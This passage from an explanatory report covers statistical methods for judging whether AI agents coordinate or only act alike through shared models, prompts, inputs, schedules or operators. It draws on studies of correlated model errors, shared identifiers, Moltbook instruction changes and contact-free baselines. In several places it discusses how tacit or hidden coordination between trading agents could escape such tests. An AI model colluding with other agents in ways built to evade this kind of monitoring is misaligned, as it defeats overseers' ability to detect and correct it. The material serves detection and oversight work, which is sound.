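Since an unmeasured source does so much harm, it might seem safest to adjust for everything on record. That can create false links of its own. Suppose two agents sell independently of each other, and the fall in the asset's price equals the sum of their sales plus noise, with all three variances equal to 1. The price is then a collider, as the alert for joint sales was. Each agent's sales have a correlation of 0.58 with the fall in price and zero with the other agent's sales, so the partial correlation given the price is

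$$r_{XY\cdot W}=\frac{0-0.58^2}{1-0.58^2}=-0.5$$

For a given fall in price, the more one agent sold, the less the other must have sold. An analyst who adjusted for the fall in price would conclude that the agents were taking turns.

*Combining multiple functional connectivity methods to improve causal inferences* (Sanchez-Romero and Cole) proposed a simple check called combinedFC. Two independent causes of a common effect are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation is non-zero because it holds the effect fixed. CombinedFC therefore starts with the partial correlations and deletes any link whose ordinary correlation is not significant. *Causally informed activity flow models provide mechanistic insight into network-generated cognitive activations* (Sanchez-Romero, Ito and colleagues) compared combinedFC with ordinary correlation, multiple regression and the PC algorithm on 200 simulated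 brain networks, each with 200 units and 1,000 observations. Multiple regression, like partial correlation, holds all the other units fixed. The PC algorithm starts with every possible link and deletes the link between two units as soon as it finds a set of other units, possibly empty, that makes the two uncorrelated when held fixed.

| Method | Share of reported links that were real | Share of real links found |
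|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 7% | 89% |
| Multiple regression | 56% | 85% |
| combinedFC | 64% | 77% |
| PC algorithm | 91% | 45% |

Adjustment clearly helped, but the networks contained more common causes and chains than common effects. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, where common effects outnumbered common causes, multiple regression produced more false links than ordinary correlation. An analyst of a real system can't tell in advance which of these patterns is more common in it. The simulations also recorded every unit, so they don't show what happens when a source is missing from the data. With the ten equal units, every correlation stays at 0.1 or higher whichever other units are held fixed, so in a long enough record the PC algorithm would keep all 45 false links.

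The combinedFC check may keep a false link if the two sellers also read the same news, because their ordinary correlation is then no longer zero. It can also delete a real link. The agent that bought half of what it saw the other sell had an ordinary correlation of zero with that agent and a partial correlation of −0.45, the same pattern that a common effect produces.

Knowing whether the agents could have affected a variable therefore matters more than the choice of method. Adjusting for a headline published before either agent acted is safe, since neither agent can have caused it. The price afterwards, a log that both agents write to, and total trading volume may all be effects of the agents' actions, so adjusting for them may be unsafe.

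### One source, different delays

Granger causality and transfer entropy use time order to look for influence between variables. For X to Granger-cause Y, the past of X must improve a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a review of causal methods for time series, adds that the improvement must persist whichever other available records the analyst includes. Transfer entropy, which *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) credits to Schreiber, measures how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about Y, rather than prediction error, so it can also detect nonlinear effects. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) states that the two are equivalent for normally distributed variables.

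Both fail in the earlier example of two agents that see the same news a minute apart. Let agent X respond after one minute and agent Y after two:

$$X(t)=Z(t-1)+e_1(t),\qquad Y(t)=Z(t-2)+e_2(t)$$

The news is again independent from minute to minute, and all three variances are 1. Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, so the prediction error has a variance of 2. X's value one minute earlier contains Z(t−2), the news that Y is about to act on, so adding that value to the prediction reduces the error variance to 1.5. The transfer entropy from X to Y is half the base-2 logarithm of 2/1.5, or about 0.21 bits per minute. In the other direction, both measures are zero. The analyst would therefore draw an arrow only from X to Y.

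A better statistic cannot fix this because, as in the case without delays, a model in which Y copies half of X's previous action and adds noise with variance 1.5 gives exactly the same joint distribution.

*A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) found in simulations that hidden inputs produced false Granger causality when they arrived with different delays, but not when they arrived simultaneously. The simultaneous inputs, however, were uncorrelated over time. If the news persists, with a correlation of 0.9 from one minute to the next, two agents that see it at the same moment will also appear to influence each other. Each agent's past gives extra information about the current state of the news, which reduces the error variance in predicting the other agent by about 5%.

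Some researchers repeat the test on the time-reversed record, expecting a real influence to appear to run the other way. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found that this guards well against some kinds of measurement noise but cannot rule out a hidden common cause. In the two agents' reversed record, for example, Y leads X, just as it would if X had influenced Y.

If the analyst has a record of the source, including it in the prediction can remove the false arrow. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) gives an example in which transfer entropy computed from two variables wrongly indicated that one affected the other, but transfer entropy that also included their common driver did not. The source must be included at the right delay. To separate X(t−1) from Y(t), the analyst must hold Z(t−2) fixed. Holding Z(t−1) fixed instead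 leaves their correlation at 0.5, because neither reflects that minute's news. Including several past values of Z avoids having to guess the delay, provided that the delays stay constant. If an agent checks its feed at irregular intervals, the analyst needs a log of when it read each item, because publication times alone do not determine which news it had seen.

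## How alike AI agents act without any contact

A record of the common causes AI agents may share should cover at least eight things, few of which outsiders can see clearly.

| What two agents may share | How it can make them act alike | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Both run the same model | Little, since agents seldom name their model |
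| Training data | Two companies trained on the same web pages | Little, since developers publish few details |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs | Both learned from the same third model | Only what developers disclose |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | Both have the same rule about when to sell | Usually nothing |
| Momentary inputs | Both read the same headline or record number | Public news, but not private messages |
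| Tool outputs | Both get the same page from a search tool | Usually nothing without the agents' logs |
| Schedule | Both check a feed every half hour | A rough estimate from time stamps |
| Human operator | One person runs both | Account details, which may be false |

Developers determine the weights, training data and any distillation before an agent starts work. The other five factors depend on whoever runs the agent, and some of them change from minute to minute. Researchers have measured the effects of most of the eight factors, though rarely one at a time. Their results show roughly how similarly agents can be expected to act without contact. An isolated baseline measures that similarity for a particular set of agents.

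### Models that make the same mistakes

Two good models often agree because both answer correctly, so researchers look at the questions both get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if both picked a wrong answer at random |
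|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than the random level, but that level is probably too low because wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that on every Helm question, three quarters of the models that go wrong choose the same wrong answer and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two otherwise unrelated models would then agree 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost as often as the real models did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. A tempting wrong answer is still a common cause of agreement, but it may have more to do with the question than with the models' training.

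Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a more realistic chance level, which they estimated for each pair of models from the wrong answers of the other 36 models in their study. They also tried to predict which pairs would share mistakes, using only the models' responses to unrelated chat prompts. They compressed the responses in pairs, reasoning that two texts produced in a similar way should compress better together than apart. Models whose responses had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was only −0.22, so the method can't predict much about any particular pair.

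Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to see which kinds of models agree most. On Helm, the estimated agreement rate is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises to 74%. Part of this increase may be a selection effect, since accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, where one wrong answer is often especially tempting. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company adds about 7 points and sharing a base architecture adds about 8.

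A regression like this can't account for undisclosed sources. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, differing on only about four of some 3,100 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between these two models. Shared weights or distillation could explain the match, but the answers alone can't show which, if either, does. An investigator who went by company names would have treated the two models as unrelated.

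Some reported correlations between models' errors are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so the outcome is itself a common cause of the correlation. If half the events happened, forecasters who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The three models may well forecast alike, but a better test would correlate their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Kim and colleagues' test of résumé ratings has a similar problem. They subtracted the same human rating from each model's rating and found a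 typical correlation of about 0.65 between the differences.

Similar judgements can have effects that look like an agreement between firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Someone who saw only the rejections might suspect a blacklist, although no firm knew what the others had decided. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, a common cause unrelated to the models.

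To work out how often two agents should act together, an investigator can use a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They apply it to errors, but it holds for any action that an agent either takes or doesn't. If two agents take the action with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their actions is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

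Two trading agents that each sell in one minute out of ten would both sell in 1% of minutes if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both sell in 3.7%. An investigator who assumed they were independent would see almost four times as many joint sales as expected, even if the agents had no contact.

Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations among 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, the two trading agents would sell together in 4.2% and 3.3% of minutes, respectively. Moving one agent to another developer's model would therefore remove only a small part of the similarity.

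### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

To measure how similarly models trade, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, separately, and averaged each model's decisions over five attempts. Each scenario included an asset's price and fundamental value. A sensible trader buys when the price is below that value and sells when it is above, so some agreement was inevitable. To remove that agreement, the researchers regressed each model's decisions on the gap between value and price and kept the residuals, the part of the decisions that the gap didn't explain. These residuals were still correlated across the 21 pairs of models.

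Such a correlation limits how far the models' deviations cancel out when many of them trade. Suppose N models have residuals with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average includes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

As the number of models grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call the floor. They estimated it at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

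| Number of models | Variance of the average, if independent | Variance of the average, with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

In the earlier model, where ten units respond equally to one source, the floor is the variance that the source adds to each unit. Here, the source is whatever makes the seven models deviate in the same direction in the same scenario.

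Shared training need not be the cause. The scenarios also varied in recent price momentum, volatility and analysts' views, and the regression removed only the effect of the price gap. Two models that both buy when prices are rising will have correlated residuals, as two people would, even if the models' developers used entirely different data. The floor therefore combines the effects of training and inputs. Averaging five attempts also removed some of the randomness in each model's answers, so single decisions by two such agents would probably be less correlated.

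The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' preferences between chatbots (p = 0.001) or by a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001). These p-values are probably too small, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and one erratic model could lower six correlations at once. Tieman and Markou handled the same problem in their 703 pairs by resampling whole models instead of pairs. The trend may also only reflect more capable models responding to more of the information in a scenario, since the regression counts any response to information other than the price gap as residual.

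Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but the test had little chance of detecting one. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers. Only seven took part, so whichever one was left out, just three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs from the Hugging Face leaderboard and found a small but clear effect. Both results are consistent with sharing a provider mattering a little.

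Ross and colleagues also suggest separating training from environment by dividing the residual into a part shared by models of the same family, a part shared by all agents in the same environment, and a part unique to each agent. On this account, any correlation between models from different families must come from the environment. But this assumes that training affects each family independently, which seems doubtful because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

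### What a shared input can do

Decisions made by the same model are not necessarily correlated. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had one model answer the same benchmark many times. When the random draws were independent, the model's successes on different questions showed no detectable correlation. Correlation appeared when all the questions in a run shared either worked examples in the prompt or a random seed, which fixes the model's random choices.

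In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found a much stronger effect from an input that few investigators would think to record, a long identifier number unrelated to the task. They formed groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model, and asked each agent whether to participate in an unspecified activity. The agents could not communicate. The group's loss was the squared difference between the fraction that participated and one third. The prompt included the identifier in most conditions.

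If four agents each participate independently with probability 1/3, their expected loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 64 groups per model in each condition.

| Identifiers given to the four agents | Average loss | Behaviour (GPT-6 Sol, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| A different random one for each agent | 0.04 to 0.05 | Close to independent choices |
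| The same random one for all four | 0.21 and 0.19 | Unanimous in 91% and 88% of groups |
| Different ones created in the same millisecond | 0.39 and 0.37 | 95% and 93% of agents participated |

If the agents had chosen independently, only 19% and 22% of the groups that shared an identifier would have been unanimous. These groups' losses imply correlations between agents of roughly 0.9 and 0.8, by the same formula as the variance floor. The losses were higher than the 0.11 that would have resulted if no agents had participated.

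Ezaki and colleagues had already found a likely mechanism by testing the models one at a time. Both models usually behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This is a reasonable way to choose at random when each agent has its own random identifier, but when all four agents share one, they apply the same rule to the same number. Identical prompts were not enough to produce the effect. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, against an expected 33%. Gemini's agents never participated without an identifier, so their constant agreement isn't evidence of correlation.

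A test for correlation can miss a common cause. The identifiers created in the same millisecond were all different, but they began with the same time stamp, which made them small numbers well inside the lowest third. If each agent participates 95% of the time, a group of four will be unanimous 81% of the time even if the agents choose independently. An analyst who compared the observed agreement with the level expected from independent agents with the same participation rate might therefore find nothing unusual. The cause can be detected only when it varies, as it did in a further experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, which used identifiers created in 2016, 2026 and 2036 and targets between 1 in 120 and 1 in 220. GPT-6 Sol participated in 95% of cases where the identifier was below the target fraction of the range and in 0.5% of cases where it was above.

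Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of one another reduced unanimity, but groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous in 61% of cases for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini. Independent choices would have given 18% and 40%. When the researchers presented the shared identifier as belonging to a record instead of to the agent, unanimity among GPT-6 Sol's groups fell to 59%, and Gemini's agents mostly stopped participating. When each agent received both its own identifier and a shared record number, it mainly used its own.

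Using models from different companies may not reduce this agreement either. On a set of 64 identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test groups that mixed models. They ran each of their studies only once, usually with a single wording of the prompt, and 21 of the 89 predictions they fixed in advance failed. The high agreement is unlikely to be tacit coordination, because the goal rewarded agents for splitting up. Ballestero and colleagues found that language models are worse than people at staying different when rewarded for it.

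Documents and tool outputs can have a similar effect. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model repeatedly extract information from the same synthetic documents, and the errors in separate readings had a correlation of about 0.72. By the floor formula, the average of any number of such readings is no more informative than about 1.4 independent ones. Bara also proved that it is generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether they draw on the same source. The results of a method for grouping duplicate reports changed greatly when the reports presented their content differently, but hardly at all when the number of underlying sources changed fourfold. An investigator therefore needs logs of what each agent read, because the similarity of two reports doesn't reliably indicate whether they came from the same document.

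A shared input can also lead agents that would otherwise agree on the right action to make the same mistake. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were neutral, every order moved the price towards the asset's true value. When all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in that direction. Unlike in the 64 scenarios, the agents had indirect contact, because they could also see a price that their own orders had moved.

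### Shared instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives thousands of agents the same instructions. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, each agent downloads an instruction file from Moltbook and works through it as a checklist. When Moltbook changes the file, the change reaches every agent that downloads it. But the agents also read one another's posts, so their similarity doesn't show how alike they would act without contact.

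*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes and compared activity before and after each one. The data cover 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
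| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents for their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% there |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
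| About 1 March | New checklist, which told agents not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that strict limits and explicit steps change behaviour, while general advice does little until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible, but the evidence for some of the changes is weak. The new files applied to the whole platform, so there was no comparison group, and other things were happening at the same time. For example, cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day after the ban, but their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by about 79%, so the ban can explain little of the drop.

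The limits on new agents provide better evidence because the change was specific. New agents commented and explored much less, but their first-day posts hardly changed, falling from 3.8 to 3.6. The limit was three posts, so some agents apparently exceeded it. It is unclear how much of the fall in comments came from agents following the file rather than from Moltbook blocking them. Either way, thousands of agents changed their behaviour together without having to agree on anything.

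Some behaviour stayed the same through all six changes. Agents described themselves in similar terms, flattered one another, used much the same vocabulary in every community and rarely returned to their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the models, but a behaviour can also persist because the relevant instruction never changed. The checklist had no instruction to look for replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March, and the data end on 9 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite this missing step as a reason why 91% of authors never commented in their own threads, so it is hard to attribute that behaviour to the models alone. Similarly, every posting example in the 41 archived files used the same community, which received 63% of all posts, although automated cryptocurrency transactions made up much of that total.

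To separate the effect of the models from that of the instructions, the researchers would have needed to compare agents that followed the same file and ran on different models. But only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude.

### Schedules and human operators

Regular schedules can make unrelated agents look synchronized. Suppose a hundred agents each act every 30 minutes, starting at random times. Any two of them have a one in fifteen chance of acting within a minute of each other, and if they do so once, they will do so every time. About 330 of the 4,950 pairs would therefore appear to act together all day. An analyst who counted each half hour as a new observation would mistakenly find overwhelming evidence of a link, because each pair's repeated matches all follow from one coincidence in their starting times.

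Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by a human. Li assumed that agents post at regular intervals unless human prompting makes the intervals irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and classified agents with a value above 1 as human-influenced. This group made up 55% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

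Li describes check-ins at least four hours apart, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues give an interval of 30 minutes, because the instructions changed on 5 February. Li's data run to 10 February, but the paper describes the older setting. The change could also have distorted Li's results. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for five days would have a value of 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed its schedule perfectly.

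The clearest sign of a common operator in Li's data comes from four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 that Li analysed. Li's larger dataset includes only about 12% of the comments posted during the period, so the accounts' share of all comments may have been much lower. Of the four accounts' comments with time stamps, 99.8% dated from 5 February, the day the check-in interval changed. More frequent check-ins can't explain this volume. The busiest account wrote 46,074 comments in total, or almost a thousand for each half hour of a single day. The platform evidently didn't enforce the limit of 100 comments a day for these accounts. Their comments also make it harder to tell how the new interval affected commenting on the rest of the platform.

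The "sub-second coordination" in Li's abstract refers to gaps between consecutive comments by the same account. On the 877 posts where two or more of the four accounts commented, the median gap between accounts was 12 seconds. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post. If their delays had been independent and followed an exponential distribution, the typical gap between two accounts would have been about eight minutes. They therefore probably shared something besides the new post itself, such as a script that worked through the same list of posts.

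Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges counts against a single operator. One person could have used several prompt templates, or several people could have run the same script. The timing is good evidence of shared software, but not of how many people used it.

The two studies also differ on how many people were behind Moltbook's agents. Li cites Wiz security researchers, who found in an exposed database that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the X accounts that owners had linked to their agents. Nearly all of the 106,916 accounts controlled exactly one agent, and they conclude that there were no bot farms. But 71% of these accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account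 had no followers. One person can register many such accounts, so the accounts don't show that each agent had a different owner.

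## Comparing agents with a baseline that has no contact

Suppose two trading agents each decide 200 times whether to sell or hold, and their decisions match 180 times. Whether that is suspicious depends on how often they would match without any contact. If they match with probability p on each of n decisions, the expected number of matches is np, with a standard error of √(np(1 − p)). The number of standard errors between the observed and expected matches is very different for a match rate of 50% and one of 88%:

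$$z_{50\%}=\frac{180-100}{\sqrt{200\times 0.5\times 0.5}}=11.3,\qquad z_{88\%}=\frac{180-176}{\sqrt{200\times 0.88\times 0.12}}=0.87$$

The first figure doesn't establish coordination, because it only rules out two unrelated agents that choose as if by coin flip. Unrelated agents that each hold 90% of the time will match more often than that, on 82% of decisions. A shared model, prompt and news feed can raise the rate further. If the same two agents match 88% of the time when no channel connects them, 180 matches are well within the range of chance.

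This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. With 190 matches, the excess over the 88% baseline would be 3.0 standard errors. But if each agent reconsiders only at every fourth decision and repeats its last choice in between, the record contains 50 independent decisions, and the excess falls to 1.5 standard errors.

It also assumes that the baseline is accurate. A rate of 88% measured on 50 isolated decisions has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%. A count of 180 matches would be 4.6 standard errors above the expected number if the true baseline were 76%, but 2.4 below it if the true baseline were 94%. Measuring the baseline on 2,000 decisions narrows the interval to about 1.4 percentage points either way.

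Using a separate baseline for each decision makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the isolated agents always match on 160 of the decisions and match 40% of the time on the other 40. The overall rate is still 88%, but only those 40 decisions can vary, so the standard error falls from 4.6 matches to 3.1. An excess of 12 matches would then be 3.9 standard errors instead of 2.6.

A result close to the baseline doesn't rule out coordination. If the agents coordinated on a random tenth of their decisions and always matched on those, the expected number of matches would rise only from 176 to 178.4. The expected excess would reach two standard errors only after about 2,900 decisions. Agents that coordinate to divide up work may even match less often than the baseline, so a shortfall may also be a sign of coordination.

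### The same evidence as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If coordinating agents would match at a rate q and isolated agents at a rate p, the ratio for 180 matches and 20 mismatches is

$$LR=\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{180}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{20}$$

With p at 88%, the result depends heavily on how often coordinating agents are supposed to match.

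| Match rate if the agents coordinate | Likelihood ratio for coordination against the isolated baseline |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 1 to 42 |
| 98% | 1 to 14 million |

A match rate of 90% fits the data best, so no rate can give a ratio above 1.5. An investigator who had put the probability of coordination at 10% should raise it to at most 14%. If coordinating agents would match almost every time, the 20 mismatches are strong evidence against coordination. Because the result depends on q, the match rate expected of coordinating agents, the investigator should choose q before looking at the record.

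The data are about 6 × 10³¹ times more probable under the isolated baseline than under coin flips. The 11 standard errors reflect this ratio, which is not evidence for coordination over shared training.

### Four ways to build a baseline

An investigator can rerun the agents without contact, or shuffle or re-pair existing records to make surrogate data, which removes one kind of dependence and keeps the rest. Each method preserves different common causes, so the meaning of any extra similarity in the original record depends on the method used.

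| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What extra similarity can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reruns with the same prompts and inputs | Shared model, training, prompts and inputs | Contact | Contact, or some other difference between the original run and the rerun |
| Agents paired across sessions with the same task | Shared model, training, prompts and task | Contact, and anything particular to one session | Contact, or an input that only that session received |
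| One agent's record shifted in time | Each agent's own habits and rate of action | Contact, shared momentary inputs and shared schedules | Contact, a shared headline or a shared schedule |
| Agent labels permuted within each time window | Anything that makes the whole population act at once | Links between particular agents | Contact between those agents, or a common cause that only they share |

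### Isolated reruns

Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without contact. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that researchers can partly avoid this problem with AI agents by replaying their interactions and changing their prompts.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* compared agents that shared a data store with agents that had no contact. In each run, two of the four agents held halves of one calculation. For example, one had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the other the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Each agent's prompt described the data store as part of its own workspace and didn't mention other agents. When all four agents shared the store, both GPT-6 Astra agents gave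 the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store, with the same prompt and tools, this never happened in either version. The private-store runs used newly drawn tasks of the same kind instead of replaying the earlier ones, and the agents still saved their results in every run.

This result is easy to interpret because the baseline is almost zero. An isolated agent could succeed only by a lucky guess. But two trading agents can easily sell at the same time without contact, so researchers have to measure their baseline.

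It can be hard to decide which inputs to replay. Suppose one agent's sale lowers the price and the other sells in response. If the rerun gives the second agent the recorded price, that agent will probably sell again. The agents are no longer in contact, but the recorded price still reflects the first sale, so the baseline includes the coordination and the comparison misses it. The investigator would have to estimate what the price would have been without the first sale.

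The rerun without contact should use the same prompts as the original, even if they mention other agents. An agent that knows it has partners can anticipate their actions without contact, so the baseline will include any tacit coordination. If the rerun dropped the mention of partners, extra similarity in the original run could come from tacit coordination instead of contact.

Extra similarity or activity in the connected runs doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate. In the second version's first set of runs, which used different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read values written by other agents in 17 of 50 runs, although no agent asked for a list of the store's contents. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent looked up a name it had used itself and found that another agent had overwritten the value. Most of the names were generic ones the model had chosen, such as "calc" and "temp". The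 agents probably overwrote each other's values because they ran the same model and so tended to choose the same names. The two agents didn't both solve the shared task in any of the 50 runs.

### Agents from separate sessions

Researchers who record two people's brain activity at once face the same problem, because two people doing the same task may have similar activity without influencing each other. *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data*, which studied mothers and young children, describes a control that pairs a child from one session with a mother from another. If the task alone explains the similarity, these pairs should be as similar as the real ones. *Having a chat and then watching a movie* matched its 198 artificial pairs on which videos they had watched and in what order, so the only difference from real pairs was that they had not taken part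 together.

For AI agents, this control requires only logs from several sessions. But any input that varied between sessions can produce a false positive. Agents that shared a random identifier, as in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, would match far more often than agents from different sessions, even with no channel between them. Pairing one trading agent's Monday trades with another's Tuesday trades has the same problem, because the news differed between the two days.

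The artificial pairs also reuse the same agents, so they are no more independent of one another than Ross and colleagues' pairs of models were. A permutation test avoids this problem by re-pairing all the sessions at once, many times, and checking how often the average similarity is at least as high as in the real pairs. With three sessions there are only six possible pairings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Five sessions allow 120 pairings, which lowers the minimum to 1/120.

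The test also assumes that the sessions are interchangeable. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) notes that shuffling trials tests this assumption along with independence. If both agents' owners raised their trading limits from week to week, agents from the same week would be more alike than agents from different weeks, even without contact.

### Shifting one record in time

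With a single long record, the investigator can shift one agent's actions by many different delays, such as an hour, and count the matches at each. This preserves each agent's own rhythm, which matters because actions often come in runs. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) simulated pairs of unrelated series of 300 steps, each with a 10% chance per step of switching to a random state. A standard test that treats every step as independent usually found a link. Harris's test compared the match at zero delay with the matches at delays of up to 19 steps in either direction, and reported a link only if zero delay gave the best match of all 39. It wrongly reported a link in 10 of 1,000 simulations.

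Harris then added a 10% chance per step that both series would switch to the same random state. The test now reported a link in 869 of 1,000 simulations, although neither series ever affected the other. The test correctly detected dependence, but all of it came from a common cause.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) describes how gravitational-wave astronomers shift one detector's record against another's to find out how often noise alone would produce a simultaneous signal. The detectors don't influence each other, so a match that survives this test is evidence of a common cause, such as a wave passing through both. When two trading agents sell after reading the same headline, the headline may be the common cause. A time shift separates each agent's sale from the headline, so it can't rule the headline out as the explanation.

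Shared schedules cause the same difficulty. Liang and colleagues proved that time-shift tests control false positives if the records are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Harris's proof requires at least one record to be stationary. Suppose two unrelated agents each sell in 20% of minutes during the same half of the day and in 2% during the other half. They will sell at the same time in about 2% of minutes, but shifting one record by half a day lowers this to 0.4%, so they will seem to sell at the same time five times as often as they would by chance. Shifting by whole days would keep the daily schedule in the baseline.

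Very short records may not allow enough different shifts. If a record changes slowly, a small shift leaves it almost unchanged, so the matches at neighbouring delays are nearly the same. For this reason, *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the method as impractical for recordings shorter than a few minutes.

### Permuting agent labels

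Murtuza's test on wiki edits used the last type of baseline, randomly reassigning author names. An investigator could do the same with ten trading agents by keeping the number of sales in each minute but shuffling which agents made them. If a headline makes all ten sell in the same minute, a time shift would flag all 45 pairs as linked, but the shuffle changes nothing, so the headline can't produce a false link.

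The test would also find nothing if all ten agents had arranged the sale on a message board, because it can only detect agents that act together more than the rest do. If three of the ten often sell in the same minute when the others don't, the test will probably flag them, but they may just run on the same model or have the same owner.

The shuffle also has to preserve when each agent is active. Two agents that trade mostly at night will often act at the same time, and this will look unusual if the shuffle reassigns some of their sales to agents that trade only by day. Shuffling only among agents that were active in the same hours avoids the problem.

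### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied surrogate data to groups of language-model agents that could not message each other. Each of ten agents guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses.

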